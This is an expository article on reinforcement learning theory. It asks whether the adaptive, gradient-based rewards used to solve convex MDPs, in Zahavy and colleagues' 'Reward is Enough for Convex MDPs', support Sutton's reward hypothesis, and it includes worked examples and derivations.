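# Whether adaptively changing rewards show that scalar reward is enough

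## Rewards, policies and goals that are not sums of reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. The designer uses the reward to specify what the agent should achieve. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

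The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that a scalar reward is enough to express any goal. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues studied a family of goals that fixed rewards cannot in general capture. They showed that an agent can still achieve these goals if an opponent keeps changing the reward in response to the agent's behaviour. The title suggests that this result supports Sutton's hypothesis. But the result can also be read as conceding that fixed rewards are not enough, because a reward that depends on the agent's past behaviour may be a way of solving the task rather than a statement of it.

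### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, fixed probabilities for the next state. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The results below apply to MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

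*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses an example with two states, left and right. The agent can stay in the left state or move right, but once in the right state it can only stay there. The reward is 0 for staying left and 1 for moving right or staying right.

Those payments are a *fixed reward*, which assigns a number $r(s,a)$ to each pair of state $s$ and action $a$. The number doesn't depend on the time step or on what the agent has done before. Technical papers call this a stationary Markov reward. Some of them instead minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

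A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and a randomised policy assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action in each state. A policy is stationary if the rule is the same at every step. More general policies can depend on the whole history. The left-right process has only two deterministic stationary policies, always stay and always move, and its randomised stationary policies are described by a single parameter $p$, the probability of staying left.

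*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that, with an ordinary reward, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. The agent therefore can't do better by acting randomly or using memory, though policies that do so may be equally good.

### Return and occupancy

To compare policies one has to add up rewards over an endless run, and there are two usual ways of doing it. The *discounted return* counts later rewards for less, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

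$$J = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the randomness in the process and the policy. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only scales the return so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1. The *average return* weights all steps equally. It is the limit of the expected reward per step as the run grows longer.

Both returns have a second form, which replaces the sequence of events by a tally of them. The *occupancy measure* of a policy, written $d$, gives the share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. In the discounted case

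$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

and in the average case $d(s,a)$ is the plain long-run share of steps. Either way the entries are never negative and they add up to 1.

The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair at that step times its reward. Weight each step by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and add over all steps. Because $r(s,a)$ does not depend on $t$, it comes out of the sum over time, and what remains inside is the occupancy. So

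$$J = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

This expression is an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The return depends on the policy only through $d$, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same return under every fixed reward, even if they look quite different step by step.

In the left-right process, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let the agent start in the left state. If it always stays, it spends all its discounted time on staying left, and its return is 0. If it always moves from the left state, it spends 0.1 of its discounted time on moving and 0.9 on staying right, for a return of 1. If it stays or moves with equal probability at each step in the left state, it spends 1/11 of its discounted time on staying left, 1/11 on moving and 9/11 on staying right. Its return is then $0\cdot\tfrac{1}{11} + 1\cdot\tfrac{1}{11} + 1\cdot\tfrac{9}{11} = \tfrac{10}{11}$.

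### The shape of what is achievable

An agent cannot bring about just any list of shares. It can spend time in the right state only by first getting there. For the discounted case the restriction is one bookkeeping equation per state,

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\,|\,s',a')\,d(s',a'),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and $P(s\,|\,s',a')$ the probability of arriving there from $s'$ after action $a'$. Time spent in a state equals time from starting there plus time that flows in from elsewhere. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, call these the Bellman flow equations. They are linear in $d$, and together with the condition that no share is negative they mark out a *polytope*, the counterpart in any number of dimensions of a polygon: flat sides, a finite number of corners, no dents and no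 holes.

Every point $d$ of this polytope corresponds to a stationary policy, given by $\pi(a|s) = d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. In states the agent never visits, the policy can use any distribution over actions.

The corners of the polytope are the occupancies of the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof in two steps. First, if a deterministic policy's occupancy were a blend of two others, neither could put weight on an action that policy never takes, because the weights cannot be negative and so cannot cancel. Both would then match the deterministic policy's actions in every state that policy visits, so all three occupancies would be the same. Second, every corner of a polytope is the only maximum of some linear function, so each corner here is the only optimal occupancy for some reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal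 policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) starts from the deterministic policies' points and defines the same polytope as the set of all their weighted averages. A fixed reward is a linear function on that set, so finding the best policy is a linear program, which means finding the point farthest in one direction within a flat-sided shape.

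Averaging occupancies is not the same as averaging action probabilities. In the left-right process, the coin-tossing agent lies on the line between the two deterministic policies, but only 1/11 of the way from "always move" to "always stay", because one toss in favour of moving determines the rest of the run. To reach the midpoint with a stationary policy, the agent has to stay left with probability 10/11 at each step. It can also reach the midpoint by tossing a fair coin once, before the first step, to choose which deterministic policy to follow from then on. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) call this a mixture of policies in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, and its occupancy is the weighted average of the component policies' occupancies.

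For average returns, the result needs an extra condition. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove the matching theorem for processes that are *unichain*, meaning that under any stationary policy there is only one set of states among which the agent keeps circulating in the long run. The left-right process is not unichain. An agent that never moves stays on the left forever, and one that moves with any positive probability eventually ends up on the right and stays there, so no stationary policy divides its long-run time evenly between the two. A policy that changes over time can do so in expectation by moving with probability one half at the first step and never moving after that.

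### Convex goals

Once behaviour is a point $d$ in a polytope, a goal can be any function of that point. A *convex MDP* is the problem

$$\min_{d\in\mathcal{K}} f(d),$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the polytope of achievable occupancies and $f$ is convex. A function is *convex* if its value at a blend of two points is never more than the same blend of its values at those points. Its graph is a bowl, possibly with flat stretches, and has no second, shallower dip in which a search could get stuck. A linear function meets the condition with equality. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore the special case $f(d) = -\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. Maximising a concave function, an upside-down bowl, is the same problem with the sign changed.

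The *gradient* of $f$ at an occupancy is a list of slopes, one for each state-action pair. Each slope is the rate at which $f$ rises as that pair's share increases. The gradient is the same at every occupancy if $f$ is linear, and changes with the occupancy if $f$ curves.

The function $f$ is bowl-shaped in the occupancies, but it may not be in the policy's action probabilities. Hazan and colleagues give a six-state process in which averaging two policies state by state produces a policy that spreads its visits over states less evenly than the two policies do on average.

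Goals of this form turn up all over the field, often in work that never uses the phrase "convex MDP".

One such goal is imitating an expert. The designer estimates the expert's occupancy $d_E$ from demonstrations and sets $f(d) = \lVert d - d_E\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the agent's shares and the expert's. Zahavy and colleagues cover this under its older name, apprenticeship learning.

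Exploration is another such goal. An agent with no task yet may benefit from seeing as much of its surroundings as it can. Hazan and colleagues formalise this as maximising the entropy $-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is the total share of state $s$. Entropy is highest when all states have equal shares.

A designer may also want high reward subject to a limit on expected cost, as with a self-driving car that should be quick without exceeding some level of expected risk. The objective and the limit are both linear in $d$, and the limit excludes part of the polytope. Setting $f$ to infinity on that part puts the problem in the form above. Szepesvári adds a second reward to the left-right process, identical to the first except that moving right gives a reward of $-1$, and requires its expected value to be at least 0. Suppose that only the first step counts and that the process starts on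 the left three times in four. Always moving violates the requirement. Never moving is the only deterministic policy that meets it, and earns 0.25 on the first reward. Moving with probability 1/3 just meets the requirement and earns 0.5.

The last example is a concave utility of several returns. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, consider a mobile-phone base station where each user has a separate reward, and maximise a measure of fairness across the users' average returns. Each return is linear in $d$, so a concave function of the returns is also concave in $d$.

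### Two actions, used equally

Agarwal and Aggarwal mention in passing the simplest case, a scheduler with one state that has to share a resource fairly between two users. A deterministic policy always serves the same user. With a suitable $f$, the problem is a convex MDP small enough to work through by hand.

Let there be one state and two actions, A and B. The occupancy is $d = (x,\,1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of steps on which the agent takes A. The polytope is a line segment, with "always A" at one end, $(1,0)$, and "always B" at the other, $(0,1)$. Take as the goal the minimum of

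$$f(d) = x^2 + (1-x)^2.$$

Multiplying out gives $f = \tfrac12 + 2\,(x-\tfrac12)^2$, so $f$ measures how far the agent is from using both actions equally. Apart from the constant $\tfrac12$, it is the imitation objective above for an expert who uses A and B equally often.

| Policy | $x$ | $f(d)$ | Gradient $(2x,\ 2(1-x))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| A three times in four | 3/4 | 5/8 | (3/2, 1/2) |
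| Even mixture | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1, 1) |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | (0, 2) |

Both deterministic policies score 1, the worst possible value. The minimum, 1/2, is at the even mixture, and no fixed reward has that mixture as its only optimum. The gradient column shows how the gradient changes with the policy because $f$ is curved. When the agent always takes A, a little more A raises $f$ at rate 2 and a little more B raises it at rate 0. At the even mixture, the two rates are equal.

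An agent can produce the even mixture in several ways. It can toss a fair coin at every step. It can alternate between A and B, which gives $x = \tfrac12$ exactly in the long-run average, though with discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$ the first action gets about 0.53 because earlier steps count more. Or it can toss the coin once and repeat the chosen action forever, in which case each run contains only one action and the even split appears only across many runs.

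The definition of a convex MDP does not separate these cases, because $d$ is an expectation over runs. This makes no difference when $f$ is linear, but it can when $f$ is curved. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, show that a policy chosen for its expected occupancy can do much worse when the score comes from a handful of episodes. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, find that the gap can persist even when each run is infinitely long, and one of their proofs uses the same sum of squares. For example, the expected occupancy of the agent that tosses its coin once scores 1/2, but each of its runs scores 1.

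## What the claim that reward is enough can mean

At least three claims go by some version of the phrase "reward is enough". Sutton proposed in 2004 that maximising reward can express any goal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward can give rise to intelligence. Zahavy and colleagues proved in 2021 that any algorithm that solves ordinary reinforcement learning can serve as a subroutine for solving convex MDPs. An argument for one claim may support neither of the others, so it helps to have a separate name for each sense of "enough".

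### Specification, solution and emergence

Reward is enough in the sense of *specification* if there is one fixed reward for which every policy with the highest return achieves the goal. In the earlier problem with actions A and B, the goal is to use both equally. A reward of 1 for either action doesn't specify this goal, because it makes "always A" and "always B" optimal as well as the even mixture. An agent that maximises this reward therefore has no reason to prefer the mixture.

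Reward is enough in the sense of *solution* if a learner that can only maximise reward can find the right policy once something else supplies it with suitable rewards. The learner doesn't need access to the goal. A second program can hold the function $f$ and use it to compute the next reward from what the learner has done so far.

Reward is enough in the sense of *emergence* if maximising reward gives rise to intelligence. On this view, an agent in a rich environment will acquire abilities such as perception and language because it needs them to get more reward.

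Specification implies solution, at least in a finite MDP, because the designer can give the fixed reward to the learner. Solution doesn't imply specification, because a changing reward can lead a learner to the even mixture of A and B, although no fixed reward specifies that goal. Emergence is separate from both, since an animal might become intelligent by maximising one particular reward even if there are many other goals that no reward can specify.

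### Sutton's wording

Sutton's hypothesis is mainly about how goals can be specified. Sutton proposes that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of "a received scalar signal" (quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

Parts of Sutton's wording are strict. "All" means that a single goal that reward can't capture would refute the hypothesis, and "cumulative sum" means that rewards are added up rather than combined in some other way. But "well thought of" is loose, since Sutton didn't say how good the fit has to be. He also didn't say that the reward has to be fixed, so a number that another program recalculates every round from the agent's past behaviour is still a scalar signal that the agent receives.

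Specification as defined above is therefore stricter than what Sutton wrote, and convex goals are counterexamples to the stricter version. Someone who appeals to changing rewards to defend Sutton's literal hypothesis would have to show that the agent maximises the expected sum of the changing signal, and that doing so amounts to pursuing the original goal.

Later papers differ in how they state the hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among three assumptions that have shaped the field, and their abstract shortens it to a claim about maximising "a reward signal", without "scalar" or "sum". Bowling and colleagues keep the full sentence and ask which requirements a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to be true. If there are such requirements, the hypothesis holds for all goals only if anything that fails them doesn't count as a goal.

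### Silver and colleagues on intelligence

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that an agent's intelligent abilities all emerge in service of one end, "the maximisation of reward". The abilities they discuss are knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. Their examples include a squirrel, whose reward might be survival time, reproductive success or the avoidance of pain, and a kitchen robot, whose reward might be how healthily its user eats or how much positive feedback the user gives.

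McGill University lecture slides based on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, contrast this with a traditional approach in which each ability has its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception. The slides have the subtitle "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". On that wording, having a goal and acting in a world matter much more than whether the goal is a single number.

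Silver and colleagues do mean a single number, although their hypothesis doesn't include the word "scalar". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point to Silver and colleagues' definition of a reward as "a special scalar observation". Silver and colleagues add that such a signal can represent many kinds of goal. A designer can use it to weight several objectives against one another, to balance early gains against later ones, or to make the agent seek or avoid risk. They accept that formulating multi-objective and risk-sensitive problems separately, as other researchers do, may suit particular applications, but they treat these problems as special cases. They argue that a specialised solution usually doesn't generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward will solve the special cases too. Vamplew and colleagues reply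 that problems with several rewards are the more general case, since a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry.

The remark about weighted combinations is correct as far as it goes. Suppose a designer wants a car to maximise twice its return for speed plus its return for comfort. Returns are linear in the occupancy, so the weighted sum of the two returns is the return of the weighted sum of the two rewards:

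$$2\sum_{s,a} r_1(s,a)\,d(s,a) + \sum_{s,a} r_2(s,a)\,d(s,a) = \sum_{s,a}\big(2r_1(s,a)+r_2(s,a)\big)\,d(s,a).$$

The fixed reward $2r_1 + r_2$ expresses this goal exactly. It doesn't follow that a fixed reward can express a goal that combines the returns differently, such as by limiting one of them or measuring fairness between them.

Attitudes to risk are harder to express as a scalar reward. An agent might value the total it collects in a run by the square root of that total. The first unit is then worth 1 to it and the second only about 0.41, so the value of a unit depends on how much the agent has already collected. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect this unless the state includes the running total. If it does, the designer can set the reward at each step to the increase in the square root, and over a finite run without discounting these rewards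 add up to the square root of the final total. So the reward can be scalar, as Silver and colleagues say, but the designer may have to enlarge the state to keep the reward function fixed.

The main hypothesis doesn't depend on either remark. It requires that maximising some rewards calls for the abilities on the list, not that every goal has a reward, so the two-action problem is no objection to it. Equally, a theorem about finding policies in a finite MDP is no evidence that language or social intelligence will emerge. The argument about special cases is different because it concerns solution, specifically whether methods for ordinary rewards will carry over to other problems.

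### Two readings of the reward hypothesis

In 2020, the year before both of these papers, Szepesvári separated questions of specification from questions of method in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Szepesvári reads Sutton as giving advice on research strategy, namely that, given the current state of the field, researchers will make the fastest progress by focusing on problems with a single objective. A narrower reading, which concerns specification, is that a single reward function is enough for whatever problem we want an intelligent agent to solve. The advice could be good even if this narrower claim is false.

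People often find it easiest to describe a problem in terms of several objectives. Szepesvári's examples include a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. Such examples alone don't refute the narrower reading, because it might be possible to merge the objectives into one reward afterwards.

Suppose an agent should maximise the return from $r_0$ while keeping the return from $r_1$ above some threshold. The obvious way to merge the two rewards is to pick a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and give the agent the single reward $r_0 + \lambda r_1$. With the right $\lambda$, one might hope, the agent will satisfy the constraint without having it imposed separately.

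The left-right process shows what goes wrong. In the constrained version from the previous section, where only the first step counts, the best permitted policy moves right from the left state with probability $q = \tfrac13$. For any $q$, the first reward has an expected value of $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 q$ and the second $\tfrac14 - \tfrac34 q$, so the combined reward has the expected value

$$\tfrac14(1+\lambda) + \tfrac34(1-\lambda)\,q.$$

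No value of $\lambda$ makes $q = \tfrac13$ the only best policy. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best policy is to always move, which violates the constraint. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best policy is to never move, which satisfies the constraint but earns less on the first reward than $q = \tfrac13$. At $\lambda = 1$ the term with $q$ disappears, so every policy is equally good, including those that violate the constraint.

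Szepesvári calls the mistake the scalarisation fallacy and gives a general argument that covers more than weighted sums. Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so if no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, every fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that does not solve it.

The argument has limits. It assumes that the states and actions stay the same. Szepesvári denies only that a constrained problem can in general be recast as an ordinary MDP with the same state-action space. With some constraints, the first reward is still sufficient by itself. For example, if the left-right process starts on the left no more than half the time, always moving satisfies the constraint. When randomness is necessary, there is always an optimal stationary policy that randomises in at most $n$ states, where $n$ is the number of constraints.

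The discussion so far concerns only which policy is best. As Szepesvári describes it, a 2013 survey of multi-objective decision-making by Roijers, Vamplew, Whiteson and Dazeley takes the hypothesis to require more, namely a single reward that gives every policy the same value as the combined objectives do. Szepesvári finds this a rather specific interpretation, and it is certainly much harder to satisfy. In the problem with A and B, it would require a linear function to equal 1 at both ends of a line and 1/2 in the middle, which is impossible.

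Szepesvári uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why putting the correct weight on a constraint isn't sufficient. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well on average, even always playing rock. But if a player always plays rock, the opponent could notice and switch to paper. Similarly, the weight on the constraint restrains the agent only if it can change when the agent's behaviour changes.

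Szepesvári's remedy is to raise the constraint's weight in the reward while the agent is violating the constraint and lower it otherwise, as the agent adjusts its policy in small gradient steps. Szepesvári simulated this on a problem with one state and two actions, where the agent has to take the first action as rarely as possible but at least half the time. When the weight adjusted faster than the policy, the policy settled on taking the first action half the time. When the policy adjusted faster, it kept swinging between the two extremes. Even the successful version converged slowly and with oscillations, which Szepesvári found worrying in such a simple problem. The post left open whether the method can be proved to work.

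Szepesvári concludes that, on the narrower reading, the hypothesis "appears to be limiting" unless the problem has no such constraints. But methods for a single reward are useful as parts of methods for constrained problems, which supports the research advice to give priority to understanding simple problems thoroughly over working on more complex ones. The remedy is itself an adaptive reward, but Szepesvári didn't count it in favour of the claim that a single reward function suffices. In the terms used here, Szepesvári rejects specification for constrained problems and argues for solution without proving it.

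### The title and the abstract

Zahavy and colleagues, who cite Szepesvári's post, extended this approach to convex goals in general and proved that it works, which is a strong claim about solving such problems. In their method, a cost player recalculates the reward each round, an ordinary learner maximises the current reward, and the average of the learner's policies approaches a solution. The theorem is about the average, so individual policies can keep swinging between extremes. For practical problems, they advise using a learning algorithm that already performs well on ordinary rewards.

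Zahavy and colleagues deny in their abstract that fixed rewards can specify convex goals. In the version for the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning, they wrote that convex goals "cannot, in general, be formulated in this manner", meaning with a fixed reward. Their latest revision, from June 2023, leaves out "in general". The earlier wording is more accurate, because linear goals are convex too, and even a curved goal can have its optimum at a corner of the polytope. If the goal in the problem with A and B were to minimise $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the share of A, the only solution would be "always A", and maximising a fixed reward of 1 for A would give the same solution.

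Critics don't need to prove that fixed rewards fall short, because the authors concede this in the abstract. The dispute is over what the theorem shows. If "enough" in the title means that a reward-maximising learner is a sufficient mechanism, the title describes the result fairly. The changing reward can also be counted as a statement of the goal, in which case the result looks like support for Sutton's hypothesis as literally worded. Neither abstract explains the title, and the authors kept it when they revised the paper.

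Although the titles are similar, there is little basis for treating Zahavy and colleagues' theorem as an intended defence of Silver and colleagues' claim about intelligence. Satinder Singh co-wrote both papers, and Zahavy and colleagues thank Doina Precup, who co-wrote Silver and colleagues' paper, for comments. But their reference list doesn't include that paper.

The two papers disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues regard maximising cumulative reward as the general problem and multi-objective learning as a special case, while Zahavy and colleagues regard ordinary reinforcement learning as a special case of the convex MDP. Their theorem gives some support to Silver and colleagues' argument about special cases, since algorithms built for cumulative reward can also be used for convex goals. But for those goals, the algorithms need a second program that has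 access to $f$ and keeps changing the reward.

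## How a changing reward reaches a goal that no fixed reward picks out

### Why one well-chosen reward leaves a tie

The second program can't just compute the right reward at the start and keep it fixed. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some MDPs and some convex functions $f$, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as $f$. As with Szepesvári's constrained problems, this is because some convex goals, such as maximum entropy, have no deterministic solution.

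In the problem with actions A and B, if a fixed reward is higher for one action, the only optimal policy is always to take that action. If the reward is the same for both, every policy is optimal.

This result is weaker than it may sound. If $f$ is differentiable, there is always a fixed reward that makes the solution *an* optimal policy. Suppose $d^*$ minimises $f$ over the polytope. Moving from $d^*$ towards any other achievable occupancy $d$ can't lower $f$, so the slope in that direction is not negative:

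$$\nabla f(d^*)\cdot(d-d^*) \ge 0.$$

Here $\nabla f(d^*)$ is the gradient of $f$ at the solution. If we use it as a list of costs, no occupancy has a lower cost than $d^*$. For the two-action problem, these optimal costs are $(1,1)$, so A and B each cost 1. These costs don't help the learner choose a policy, because every policy costs 1.

Szepesvári's scalarisation fallacy is to overlook this tie. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also points out that whenever the solution has to randomise, the policies tied as optimal for the merged reward fill at least a whole line segment of occupancies. A learner that stops anywhere on this segment has maximised the merged reward, but most points on it don't solve the original problem.

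The tie also matters in practice. *ReLOAD* (2023) presents a learning method for constrained MDPs and tests an agent that optimises the fixed reward built from the optimal multipliers. That agent performs worse than the method that keeps adjusting the multipliers.

### Turning the goal into a game

A reward-maximising learner can only handle linear functions of the occupancy, so the next step is to rewrite $f$ in terms of linear functions. For any list of slopes $\lambda$, one for each state-action pair, take the plane with those slopes and shift it up or down until it just touches the graph of $f$ from below. The height of the shifted plane at $d$ is $\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)$, where

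$$f^*(\lambda) = \max_{y}\,\big(\lambda\cdot y - f(y)\big)$$

is the size of the shift. The function $f^*$ is the *Fenchel conjugate* of $f$. (In general the maximum has to be a supremum, since $f$ may only approach its bound.)

Every one of these planes lies on or below $f$. At a given $d$, the plane that touches $f$ there is the tangent, whose slopes are the gradient. A convex function is therefore the highest of its tangent planes at each point:

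$$f(d) = \max_{\lambda}\,\big(\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\big), \qquad\text{with the maximum at } \lambda=\nabla f(d).$$

For $f(d) = x^2+(1-x)^2$, the conjugate is $f^*(\lambda) = (\lambda_A^2+\lambda_B^2)/4$. At "always A", the gradient is $(2,0)$ and the formula gives $2 - 1 = 1$, which matches that policy's score.

Minimising $f$ is now a game between two players:

$$\min_{d} f(d) = \min_{d}\max_{\lambda}\,\big(\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\big) = \max_{\lambda}\min_{d}\,\big(\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\big).$$

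The policy player picks $d$ to minimize the payoff, and the cost player picks $\lambda$ to maximize it. The second equality swaps the order of their moves. It follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the payoff is linear in $d$ and concave in $\lambda$ and both players choose from convex sets. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (Wang, Abernethy and Levy, 2021) studies this game for convex functions in general.

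The swap turns the agent's problem into a reinforcement learning problem. Once the cost player has fixed $\lambda$, the term $f^*(\lambda)$ is a constant that the agent can't affect. The agent therefore only has to minimise $\lambda\cdot d$, which is the same as maximising the return from the reward $-\lambda$.

The value of the game is 1/2 whichever player commits first. If the agent commits first, it should choose the even mixture, because the cost player can then get no more than 1/2. If the cost player commits first, it should choose $(1,1)$, which yields $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ whatever the agent does. Unequal costs are worse for the cost player. Against $(2,0)$, the agent would play B, incur no cost, and bring the payoff down to $-1$.

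The swap preserves the value but no longer picks out the policy. Against $(1,1)$, "always A" also has a payoff of 1/2, but a cost player that could move again would switch to $(2,0)$ and raise the payoff to 1. Only the even mixture gives the cost player no way to raise the payoff by switching. Szepesvári makes this point about rock-paper-scissors, and it suggests letting the cost player adapt.

### The algorithm, line by line

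Zahavy and colleagues adapted their algorithm from a general method for convex optimisation that Abernethy and Wang published in 2017. They call it a meta-algorithm because the user must supply a subroutine for each player.

1. The inputs are the payoff function $\mathcal{L}(d,\lambda)=\lambda\cdot d-f^*(\lambda)$, a cost subroutine, a reinforcement learning subroutine and a number of rounds $K$.
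2. In round $k$, the cost subroutine takes the occupancies $d^1,\dots,d^{k-1}$ of all the earlier policies and outputs costs $\lambda^k$.
3. The learning subroutine takes the reward $-\lambda^k$ and outputs a policy with occupancy $d^k$.
4. After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns the average occupancy $\bar d^K = \frac1K\sum_k d^k$, along with the average of the costs.

The cost subroutine receives the payoff function, and so in effect $f$, together with the whole record of what the agent has done, while the learning subroutine receives only a table of numbers. A round lasts more than one time step. In the simplest version, the learner trains for as long as it needs on one fixed table of rewards before the table changes.

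The cost player that Zahavy and colleagues recommend in most cases is *follow the leader*, which picks whichever costs would have done best against all the policies so far. The total payoff of $\lambda$ against the first $k-1$ policies is

$$\sum_{j<k}\big(\lambda\cdot d^j - f^*(\lambda)\big) = (k-1)\big(\lambda\cdot\bar d^{\,k-1} - f^*(\lambda)\big),$$

and we already know what maximises the bracket on the right. It is the gradient of $f$ at the average past occupancy, $\lambda^k = \nabla f(\bar d^{\,k-1})$.

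The reward in each round is the negative gradient of $f$ at $\bar d$, the average of the agent's past visit frequencies. For imitation with squared differences, the reward for a state-action pair is $2(d_E-\bar d)$, which is positive wherever the expert goes more often than the agent has gone. For entropy, the reward for a state is $-\log\bar d(s)-1$, which is higher for states the agent has visited less often. If $f$ is linear, its gradient is constant, so the cost player gives the same reward in every round and the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

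Another common cost player is online mirror descent, which takes a limited step from its previous costs instead of recomputing them from the whole history. Szepesvári adjusts the constraint's weight in this way.

The simplest choice for the policy player is the *best response*, the optimal policy for the current reward, computed as if that reward would never change. Any algorithm that eventually solves an ordinary MDP can compute it. Zahavy and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state, run for long enough with suitable exploration. They do not claim that this is efficient.

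Follow the leader against best response is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956. Abbeel and Ng used essentially this procedure for apprenticeship learning in 2004, with a reward equal to the gap between the expert's occupancy and the agent's. Changing rewards of this kind are therefore much older than the claim that they show reward is enough. They also aren't specific to reinforcement learning, since Wang and colleagues recover several classical optimisation methods from the same game, including Nesterov's accelerated gradient methods. All of these methods replace a curved function with a linear one. An MDP is special only in that the linear problem is the one that reinforcement learning solves.

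### Five rounds with two actions

Suppose the cost player uses follow the leader and the agent plays the best response, choosing A whenever there is a tie. There is no history before the first round, so the costs start at $(1,1)$.

| Round | Costs of A and B | Agent plays | Average share of A | $f$ of the average | $f$ of this round's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | A (tie) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
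| 2 | (2, 0) | B | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | A (tie) | 2/3 | 0.556 | 1 |
| 4 | (4/3, 2/3) | B | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | A (tie) | 3/5 | 0.52 | 1 |

After one round of A, the gradient at "always A" assigns a positive cost to A and zero cost to B, so the agent switches to B. This evens out the average and returns the costs to $(1,1)$, where the tie-breaking rule selects A again. The pattern repeats forever. After an even number of rounds, the average is exactly the even mixture. After an odd number $k$ of rounds, the average share of A is $(k+1)/(2k)$, and $f$ exceeds its minimum by $1/(2k^2)$. By round 101, the excess is below 0.00005.

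The last column is the same in every round because the agent always follows one of the two deterministic policies, and each has the worst possible score. Nothing the agent learns in one round improves the next. Only the average across rounds achieves the goal, so anyone who stopped the procedure and kept the latest policy would have an agent that does only A or only B.

### What the theorem guarantees

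The general guarantee uses *regret*. The agent's average regret $R_\pi$ is how much higher the payoff was, on average, than it would have been with the best single occupancy against the same sequence of costs. The cost player's average regret $R_\lambda$ is how much lower the payoff was than it would have been with the best single list of costs against the same sequence of policies. Theorem 1 of Zahavy and colleagues, which they take from Abernethy and Wang, implies that

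$$f(\bar d^K) - \min_{d} f(d) \;\le\; R_\pi + R_\lambda.$$

The proof needs only the definitions. Because the payoff is linear in $d$, the best fixed costs against the average policy are also the best fixed costs against the whole sequence, which gives

$$f(\bar d^K) = \max_\lambda \frac1K\sum_k \mathcal{L}(d^k,\lambda) = \frac1K\sum_k \mathcal{L}(d^k,\lambda^k) + R_\lambda.$$

The solution $d^*$ is one of the fixed occupancies the agent could have played, so the average payoff was at most $R_\pi$ above what $d^*$ would have produced against the same costs. All the planes lie on or below $f$, so $d^*$ would have produced at most $f(d^*)$. Adding the two steps gives the theorem.

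In the run above, the agent's regret after five rounds is exactly zero, since "always B" would have done just as well against those costs. The cost player's average regret is about 0.40, mostly because the costs $(2,0)$ in the second round were a bad choice against B. The theorem therefore guarantees an error of at most about 0.40, and the actual error is 0.02. The bound is loose here because it has to hold for every convex goal, and this goal is an easy one.

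A best response never has positive regret, because the agent knows the costs before it chooses. Follow the leader and online mirror descent both have average regret of order $1/\sqrt K$ under suitable conditions on $f$. The error of the average policy then shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. When $f$ curves strongly enough, follow the leader can have considerably lower average regret.

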